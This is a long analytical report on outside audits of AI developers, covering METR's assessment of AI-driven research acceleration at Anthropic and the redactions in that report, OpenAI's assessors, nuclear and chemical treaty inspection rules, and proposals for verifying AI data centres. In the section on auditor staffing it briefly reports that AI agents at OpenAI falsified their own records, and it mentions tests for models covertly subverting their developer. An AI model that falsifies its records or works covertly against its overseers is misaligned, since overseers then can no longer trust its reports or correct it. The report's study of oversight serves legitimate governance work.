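Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. No other evaluator has this much access. Anthropic is also in talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

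A narrow review can still be thorough, since SecureBio knows far more about biological weapons than a general auditor would. The requirement for approval is a greater weakness, because the public might never learn what SecureBio had found if Anthropic refused permission. Anthropic also decides who gets into which tier, and experts quoted by the same outlet were concerned that both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

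### The assessment of Anthropic's AI research

On 5 November METR published its most detailed account of work inside a single developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerns how much AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. A large speedup could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than a company's safety plans assume.

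This work began before the October arrangement and followed different rules. METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than it has over the work of METR's six embedded employees. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the two projects are separate.

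METR saw a great deal. Its summary of the data is quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves). Among other things, METR received:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- past figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and use of compute
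- training compute in many areas of the company's work
- headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time, and counts of the code that teams produced
- staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance on a wide scope for the interviews, excluding particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide relevant data that it considered too sensitive.

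The training compute figures came closer than anything else published that year to the compute accounting described earlier, but METR used them to find out whether faster growth in compute explained the faster progress. METR was confident that it didn't. An auditor looking for an undeclared training run would have to compare such figures with the chips that Anthropic owns and rents.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on measuring this acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Without them, METR would probably have needed far longer than 11 weeks. But they had also helped to form Anthropic's view of the question, and they guided METR through the evidence. METR could reduce their influence by asking some of the same questions of staff who had no part in the measurements,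 and its other interviews may have done this.

#### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

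The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

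The choice of models also changed the result. METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, while someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. An equally skilled outside analyst would therefore have reached a different answer without access to the unreleased models.

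According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew these models only by codenames such as "Model 3" and understood that Anthropic used other names internally. The codenames are harmless in a study of benchmark scores, but an auditor who wanted to trace one of the models through the scheduler logs or the checkpoint registry would first need Anthropic to match the codenames to its internal names.

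Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. Users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these reports with caution because some of the answers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI. Even if staff are 12 times as productive at some tasks, the whole company may not move 12 times as fast, since work may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for other people to make decisions.

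METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information. A team that had left after three weeks might have published one of those earlier views. thezvi adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the assessment that matters most for predicting what happens next.

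#### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

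Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic removed the information because it was commercially sensitive and because it could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

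The second reason is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor, including careless ones. But both reasons would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages, so a reader can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. Anthropic also had another interest in what the report contained, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A second outside team could read the full version and say whether it agreed with METR, which would give the public some check on METR's judgment while revealing little to competitors.

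Redacting a passage harms an audit differently from refusing to hand over a record. METR had seen the redacted evidence and could take it into account in its conclusions, but it could only report that the data Anthropic withheld was missing. How auditors handle each case depends on whether they are conducting a cooperative review or an adversarial inspection.

#### One private document

METR's access also let it compare two versions of the same document. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models and shared a fuller private version with METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible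 that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was accurate if that estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than two, but most readers would have imagined a figure well below two. KSL quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

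METR had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, in May, with less access. METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected to a survey of how staff used the models, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see, and METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. By November, METR had enough data to put forward its own estimate.

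A comparison like this takes an auditor little effort. The developer has to provide only one extra document, which it has usually written already, and the auditor can go straight to the passages that differ. Before asking for any logs, an auditor with only a few days could reasonably ask for the unredacted information that California's SB 53 requires developers to keep.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, seven weeks after it promised in the White House Accord to work with an outside auditor. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, could learn a lot from agent transcripts. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI systems. Its methods require the model's parameters, so a checkpoint would be more useful to it than a year of committee minutes.

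OpenAI's list of what the assessors may receive includes source code as well as training data. This is broader in one respect than METR's access at Anthropic, because the code that trains a model normally reveals its architecture, which Anthropic has put off limits. But "may" lets OpenAI give any one assessor much less than the full list. If the assessors are free to publish the requests that OpenAI turns down, readers will learn more from those than from the list.

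If Apollo's six assessors work full-time for all four months at OpenAI, they will spend about 100 person-weeks there, nearly four times as many as METR spent assessing Anthropic's research. If the four months began when OpenAI signed the agreement, they would end in March 2027. Apollo's assessors will work with models, records and staff, as METR's team did in July, and nothing on the published list refers to a data centre.

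### Can six people cover a company?

Six people can't read everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents produce. If a company has 3,000 staff, 15 interviews cover one employee in 200. A problem in a team that METR never visits could go unnoticed for years. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But the biggest American banks have dozens of resident examiners, whose powers come from law.

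Outside auditors have so far achieved more than their small numbers would suggest. At OpenAI, three outsiders reconstructed how hundreds of agents had organised themselves and found that some agents had falsified their own records. At Anthropic, an outside team equivalent to two and a half people showed that a published risk report had understated how fast the company was moving. Both teams told the public something important that the company hadn't made clear.

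But these teams started with a question to answer. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach when METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI, and Anthropic had been measuring its own acceleration for months. Neither case shows that a small team would discover a problem nobody had reported, which many people will expect of an embedded evaluator. To test this, a company could plant a few realistic failures in its records, with the consent of METR's managers but without telling the six employees, and count how many they found.

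A larger team at OpenAI could have checked more of Sol's work, but the most serious limits would have remained. Even thirty researchers would have been confined to the week that OpenAI chose and unable to query the main model. At Anthropic, a larger team would have faced the same redactions. In these engagements, the terms of access restricted the findings more than the number of staff did, so a company that wants more convincing audits should probably broaden those terms before it admits more auditors.

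The number of auditors and their mix of skills would matter more if they began to examine hardware. METR's staff are experts in testing AI models and agents. Hardware audits involve different work, such as counting chips, tracing cables and comparing meter readings with job logs, at sites that often belong to other companies. Six people in a San Francisco office could request inventories and cloud bills, but someone else would probably have to visit the sites.

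## How inspectors choose sites when they cannot assume good faith

Foreign inspectors have visited sensitive sites for decades under treaties between states that do not trust each other. The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building any, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that chemical plants are not making poison gas. Both have far more sites than inspectors, and both must allow for the possibility that a host is lying. Most proposals for inspecting AI data centres borrow from their rules.

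### Declared nuclear sites

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreements follow a template from 1972, known as INFCIRC/153. The state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and its operators keep accounts of the material. Inspectors test the accounts with a simple sum:

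opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure only 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which the IAEA treats as enough plutonium for one bomb. Critics cited by Baker say the agency's estimates of how much material a bomb needs may be two to eight times too high. Measurement error could explain the gap, so the inspectors would ask for an explanation and might have the plant stop production while they count again.

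The IAEA carries out a full stocktake every year at most of the roughly 700 facilities under its safeguards, so it seldom has to choose between declared sites and instead decides how often to return and what to measure. Visits are usually one month, three months or a year apart, depending on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon.

The template also limits the inspection effort. At plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling for routine inspection is normally

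30 × √E person-days a year,

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. A plant with an E of 400 can receive up to 600 person-days, and a plant with an E of 1,600 up to 1,200. Larger plants therefore get less scrutiny per kilogram.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually give a day's notice of a routine visit to the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. But the IAEA's template safeguards agreement also allows some routine visits without notice, on the principle of random sampling. To check deliveries, the IAEA combines random visits with mailbox declarations, which the operator files when material arrives. The operator then keeps the material in place for a set time. Because the operator has to file before it knows whether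 anyone is coming, it can't adjust the declaration to suit the visit. An AI developer could do the same by sending its auditor each day's job log before the auditor randomly picks which days to check.

In recent years the IAEA has planned inspections around the whole state as well as each facility. Its analysts work out the plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, and direct inspectors to the steps that matter most. In Baker's example, a state has no plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, so the IAEA might inspect its used fuel less often and its uranium enrichment plants more often. By the end of 2017 the IAEA had written such plans for 62 states.

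It is sensible for the IAEA to save effort by checking used fuel less often in a state that it believes has no secret extraction plant, but an error about one site can weaken inspections at the others. If the state did have such a plant, the IAEA would be checking the fuel less often just when it mattered. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake by relaxing its checks on small data centres because it believed a country had no way to link them together.

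### Nuclear sites that nobody declared

As far as Baker could establish, no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these agreements. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the agreements were in force, and routine safeguards did not reveal them. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and other governments learned how far it had got only after defeating Iraq in 1991. Good coverage of declared sites probably encourages a state that wants to cheat to do so at undeclared ones.

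The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must also declare the other buildings on its nuclear sites, its mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to these places with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there, which addresses the trick that Iraq used.

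The protocol forbids the IAEA from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors can choose which buildings to visit on nuclear sites without a specific suspicion, but elsewhere they generally need a question or inconsistency to resolve. They can name any other location in the country and ask to take environmental samples there, for instance by wiping surfaces with a cloth that picks up uranium particles. A state that can't admit them must make every reasonable effort to meet their requirements at a neighbouring location or by other means.

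The wider declaration also makes discoveries easier to interpret. Finding a centrifuge workshop would prove little if the state had no duty to declare it. Once the duty exists, an undeclared workshop is itself a breach, and inspectors don't have to show what it was for.

The IAEA still needs to know which location to name, and it depends heavily on national intelligence agencies for that. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on intelligence tips, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council. Intelligence agencies have spies, intercepted messages and better satellite images than the IAEA, but they also serve governments that may want a particular country inspected. When an agency suspects a site, an IAEA visit can produce evidence that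 other states will believe.

Checking a state for undeclared nuclear material or activities is slow. According to its report for 2021, the IAEA had not finished this evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Inspectors of AI developers would need to work faster, since a developer can complete a large training run in a few months.

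In states that haven't signed the protocol, the IAEA can request a special inspection of places that routine visits don't cover if it considers its information about the state inadequate. It seldom does so, because states widely expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first.

### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single experiment in 1990.

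Inspectors wiped surfaces at the laboratory in Yongbyon where North Korea had separated plutonium, then sent the samples for analysis. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount of new americium in the particles shows how long ago the separation took place. After one year about 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed, and after three years about 13%.

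A single experiment should have left particles of the same age, but the analysts found signs of several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea had presented with it. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but the analysts couldn't tell from the samples how much more or where it was.

The missing waste could have helped inspectors answer that. American reconnaissance images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Workers appeared to have covered one of them with soil and trees. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

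In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The United States allowed officials to show its images to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which backed the request. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June but did not open the two sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

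The inspectors chose their sites well, using samples from a declared site to show that the declaration was incomplete and images from outside to decide where to look next. They failed because they had no way to get in when access was refused. Their right to ask for access still mattered, because it made the refusal itself a finding. As Baker explains, the IAEA can report a state without proving that it diverted nuclear material, if the state has made it impossible to verify that it didn't. In practice the IAEA tends to keep such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious breach, as it had here.

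The American images also exposed the IAEA to North Korea's accusation that it was working for the United States, and the agency could hardly deny where its evidence had come from. An inspectorate that acted on American intelligence about a Chinese data centre, or on Chinese intelligence about an American one, would face the same charge. Its position would be stronger if its own measurements had already contradicted the inspected party's declaration, as the IAEA's had in 1992.

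### How the OPCW draws chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Inspectors spend more time on plants that handle the more dangerous ones. A far larger group of plants makes ordinary organic chemicals for products such as plastics and medicines. Most could never make a weapon, but a few have equipment that someone could convert. Any plant in this group that makes more than 200 tonnes a year is open to inspection.

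The OPCW chooses among these ordinary plants by weighted random selection, usually with software. The convention names three factors for the weights: a fair spread of inspections across countries, what the OPCW knows about each plant, and proposals from member states. A plant's chance of being drawn first is its weight divided by the total, so three plants with weights of 6, 3 and 1 would have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Inspectors would visit the plant with the highest weight most often, but the managers of the third plant could never rule out an inspection.

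Other rules pull against the weights. No plant may receive more than two of these inspections a year. The yearly limit for a whole country, which also covers plants with chemicals on the third schedule, is

3 + 5% of the country's declared plants, up to a maximum of 20.

A country with 40 plants can receive five inspections a year, or one for every eight plants. A country with 400 reaches the maximum of 20, or one for every 20 plants. The limit protects countries with large chemical industries from constant visits, but it also makes each of their plants less likely to be inspected. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 170 ordinary plants a year out of more than 4,000, so the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years.

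Inspectors give at least five days' notice of a visit, which normally lasts no more than a day. They check that the plant's activities fit its declaration and, in particular, that it has none of the most dangerous chemicals. Five days may not be enough to remove every trace of a banned chemical from the pipework, but a data centre could stop a job and delete its files in minutes. Inspectors who gave a data centre five days' notice would therefore need to have secured its logs beforehand.

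Weighted selection would suit data centres well. An inspectorate could give more weight to sites with more chips, unexplained power use or a recent change of tenant, and still leave every declared site with some chance of a visit. The weights would probably cause arguments, because the United States has more large AI data centres than any other country and a draw based on chip numbers alone would send most inspectors there.

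### Challenge inspections and managed access

The convention has a stronger procedure for suspected cheating. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

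The requesting state marks a perimeter on a map around the site it wants inspected. The host may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole requested area. The host can therefore keep the inspectors farther away for a while, but it can't exclude any building in that area.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which place the team will inspect |
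| Within 12 hours of arrival in the country | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides may argue about the final perimeter |
| Within 108 hours of arrival | The team gets access inside the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects, unless both sides agree to a longer visit |

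If the host uses all the time allowed, five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. This is a reasonable compromise for drums of chemicals or racks of chips, because the team can watch the exits and check departing vehicles while it waits. But those checks don't catch data sent out over a network.

Inside the perimeter, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, or limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

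The convention's list of protective measures also includes logging off computers. This usually hinders inspectors little at a chemical plant, where the evidence they need is in the tanks and pipes. But at a data centre it would hide almost everything that shows what the chips are doing, so an AI agreement could not simply copy the list.

From 1997 until at least 2025, no state requested a challenge inspection. Such a request is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. Governments that suspected chemical attacks chose less confrontational options. After the poisonings in Salisbury in 2018, for example, Britain invited the OPCW to analyse samples on British territory. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. The right also becomes harder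 to invoke each year that states do not use it.

Wasil and colleagues suggest similar short-notice inspections for data centres. It would probably be better to let the inspectorate itself start them, as the IAEA does with complementary access. If inspectors regularly asked to see unlisted places, a single request would be weaker evidence that they thought the host was guilty.

### Proposals for AI data centres

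The proposals in the table are meant for agreements between states and assume that a government might help to hide a violation.

| Proposal | What states declare | How inspectors choose | Suspected undeclared sites | What is feasible now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Every advanced AI chip, by identifier and location, and the machines that make them | Random samples of chips, with many visits at random times and short notice | Satellites, purchase records and informants, then a challenge inspection | The visits resemble existing nuclear ones; secure ways to examine chips need development |
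| Wasil and colleagues | Data centres and their chip inventories | No rule for choosing between sites; visits may be periodic, continuous or by challenge | Satellites, power use, customs and bank data, whistleblowers | Most outside methods; inspections once someone has set the standards |
| Scher and Thiergart | Data centres that hold AI chips, with a register of owners | A random sample of the chips that should be present, with cameras between visits | Intelligence work, but mainly tracking chips from the factory | Counting and identifying chips, within a year |
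| Baker and colleagues | Uses of thousands of chips over several months | Checks on declared work, then an account of the remaining capacity | Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Those three, with fairly little preparation |

Baker describes the visits in the most detail, though he presents his scheme as an illustration, not a recommendation. Inspectors would draw identifiers at random from the declared list, and the operator would have to produce the matching chips. If a tenth of a site's chips were missing, about 30 identifiers would be enough, by the sampling formula given earlier. The agreement could require each site to keep every chip for a minimum time after delivery, to stop an operator from claiming that the missing chips had just left.

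Sampling from the list can't reveal chips that were never on it, so the inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms and check some of their identifiers against the list. They would compare the building with its declared floor plan and guard the exits of each room so that nobody could move equipment ahead of them.

Baker would also allow the most powerful chips only in factories, data centres, stores, facilities that destroy old chips, and vehicles travelling between them. A rack of such chips anywhere else would break the agreement, whatever it was computing. As in the Additional Protocol, inspectors would have to prove only where something was. This is probably the scheme's most useful idea, because location is much easier to prove than use.

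His cost estimate, mentioned earlier, assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. By comparison, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and by his rough count it examines about 140,000 items in its yearly stocktakes. He calculated that even if examining each chip put 100 others out of use for a day, the lost work would cost about three times as much as nuclear inspections do, as a share of the world economy.

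#### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote in 2024, around 500 data centres worldwide could already draw more than 10 megawatts, and most data centre power went to computing other than AI. Inspecting them all would mean entering many buildings that had no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories made the advanced chips.

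The case for tracking chips is strong for new ones. If inspectors recorded each chip as it left the factory, a state would have to steal or divert chips to equip a secret site, and the gaps would show in the register. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and Thiergart counted millions in 2024, with no central record of where they were, and factories have shipped many more since. An agreement would have to begin with an amnesty or a large search, and some chips would probably stay missing, so inspectors would need to look for buildings as well as track chips.

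Scher and Thiergart propose using cameras and guarded exits between visits to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar at a few missile factories, where the other side's inspectors kept a permanent watch on the gates. Keeping each country's AI chips in a few large data centres would also help, because inspectors would have fewer places to choose between. Companies could still own the chips and rent them out from there.

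#### What is ready

Finding out what chips have computed is harder than counting them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for this task: security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They designed the layers to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The last three need no new technology, but the first three will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems.

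*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveyed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are also the least mature. By the time they are widely used, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make the mechanisms harder to impose on everyone.

The survey argues that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof, and that it would be enough if tampering left a mark an inspector could find. The IAEA already works this way, and it checked about 25,000 seals on containers and equipment in 2019 and again in 2020. A seal won't stop anyone from opening a container, but an inspector who finds a broken one knows where to look.

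AAL-4, the highest AI Assurance Level, would apply the same approach to a company, but its designers judged it infeasible in January 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals for governing compute as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

The IAEA's first nuclear safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and states later agreed to extend them to power stations and then to undeclared sites. Baker concludes that states should set up a limited system for AI early, with rules they can easily extend. A trial at two or three data centres in different countries, which would require no new hardware, could show whether operators can present randomly chosen chips within a few hours and how much work the visits interrupt.

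### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips are in some ways easier to inspect than uranium. They are solid objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them much more exactly than they can measure nuclear material, which may be a powder or a gas that sticks to the inside of pipes. The chip supply chain is also narrower. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as nuclear plants, but a state could divide its chips among small sites that look like any other building.

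The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest on physical traces. At Yongbyon, particles on a cloth revealed work that scientists had done up to three years earlier. Once another job has overwritten an AI chip's memory, nothing in the chip shows what it computed earlier, unless someone fitted a recording device in advance. Inspectors therefore need records to learn about past work, and the host usually controls those records.

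AI chips, like nuclear equipment, can do both permitted and forbidden work. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium to 5% for power stations can also enrich it to 90% for bombs. Nuclear inspectors can tell the difference by sampling the uranium, but a training run produces a file of numbers, which an inspector must run to find out what it can do.

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could answer written questions from customers but couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment and monitor them with cameras, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could create these groups with small changes to existing equipment. The slow connections might interfere with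 legitimate work on images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limits useless. Even so, this is one of the few proposals that would let inspectors learn something about how chips are used from what they can see.

Secrecy is the hardest problem, because the logs an inspector needs also contain the company's methods. Arms inspectors have dealt with milder versions of this problem. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States opened the front ends of missiles but put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning how they were made. The treaty required only a count, but an inspector who wants to know whether a training run was legal may need to understand the company's methods.

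Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity that AI code and model weights might have in some futures to that of nuclear weapon locations. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which suggests that states will share even secrets of this kind if the agreement is valuable enough. But an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them and so obtain the model, a risk that did not arise when Soviet inspectors saw American missiles.

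One proposed compromise is for inspectors to read the code once, while the chips do permitted work, and record the pattern of power use. On later visits they would check only that the pattern still matched. A state willing to run its chips less efficiently might be able to imitate the permitted pattern, so the method would need testing by people trying to defeat it.

The amount of computing that inspectors need to find is also shrinking, whereas the IAEA has used 8 kg as a bomb's worth of plutonium for decades. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI ability by about two-thirds each year. On that estimate, a job that needed 45,000 chips when states signed an agreement would need only 5,000 two years later. If the agreement exempted sites with fewer than 6,000 chips, the job could then move to a building that inspectors had no right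 to enter.

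## How cooperative audits differ from adversarial inspections

Treaty inspections are adversarial, meaning they are designed to produce sound findings even if the host tries to deceive the inspectors. The audits inside AI companies in 2026 were cooperative, because the auditors relied on the company to supply records and answer questions in good faith. The table compares typical cases, though a particular contract or law may set different terms.

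| Point | Cooperative audit | Adversarial inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws up the list | The developer | The inspected party, but inspectors test its list against outside evidence |
| Who picks from it | Developer and auditor by agreement; an embedded team may pick freely outside excluded categories | The inspectors, at random or on suspicion |
| Notice | Usually days or weeks; none for files an embedded auditor can already open | Hours or days, sometimes none |
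| Whether staff may speak alone | If the company agrees | If the law or treaty provides for it |
| What the host may shield | Whatever the contract excludes | Secrets unrelated to the question, if the host answers it another way |
| What a refusal means | A gap for the auditor to report | A breach in itself |
| Who acts on findings | Managers and the board; the public can react if the auditor publishes | A regulator, a court or other states |

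The difference in how refusals are handled probably matters most for selection. In a cooperative audit, the developer can remove a record from the sample by declining to hand it over, and the contract may allow this. Under a treaty's managed access rules, a host that withheld a record would still have to resolve the inspectors' concern.

### The case for cooperation

One reason to cooperate is that employees know where the problems are. An engineer can tell an auditor in a minute which monitor keeps failing, while the auditor might need weeks to discover it from the logs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Talking to staff is probably the quickest way to do that.

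But employees can report only what they have noticed. OpenAI's staff didn't realise for two months what their agents were doing, so in June they couldn't have directed an auditor to the problem. Employees may also say less in front of colleagues. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, companies and evaluators discussed having company staff observe embedded teams. The aim was to prevent leaks of trade secrets, but the observers would also see which employees spoke to the auditors.

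Supporters of cooperation also argue that auditors get deeper access when a company grants it voluntarily than when the law compels it, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to "materials", while METR's team at Anthropic has desks and accounts and can ask a colleague what a file means. A company under a legal order has good reason to hand over only what the order names.

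However, a company can withdraw voluntary access or change its terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic's position on what evaluators could publish appeared to loosen between 5 and 8 October, though Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its discussions. Terms could presumably tighten just as quickly unless a contract fixes them.

The company also helps set the scope of a cooperative audit. Apollo Research will test four claims at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developer) during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints, along with behaviours that its monitoring had flagged, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. To test a claim that something never happened, Apollo would also need transcripts that no monitor had flagged, preferably drawn at random.

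Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then verify or falsify. This gives auditors a definite target, but they may overlook risks the developer has made no claims about, so they should be able to add claims of their own.

The last argument is that trust keeps records candid. An engineer who expects a friendly reader may write that the team skipped a test for lack of time, but may leave that out if they expect a prosecutor. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured the effect at an AI company.

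Trust can make the auditor less candid too. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations affected its spring report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived, but emphasis affects which findings most readers notice. The article also mentions an open letter in which more than 200 scientists and researchers called for fully independent reviews and protection for auditors from company retaliation.

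### The case for adversarial inspection

An adversarial inspection makes sense only if a developer could deceive an auditor and gain by it. The gain could be large, since the leading companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and a bad finding just before a share sale could cost them billions. A developer could also deceive an auditor in practice, because its own software writes most of the records.

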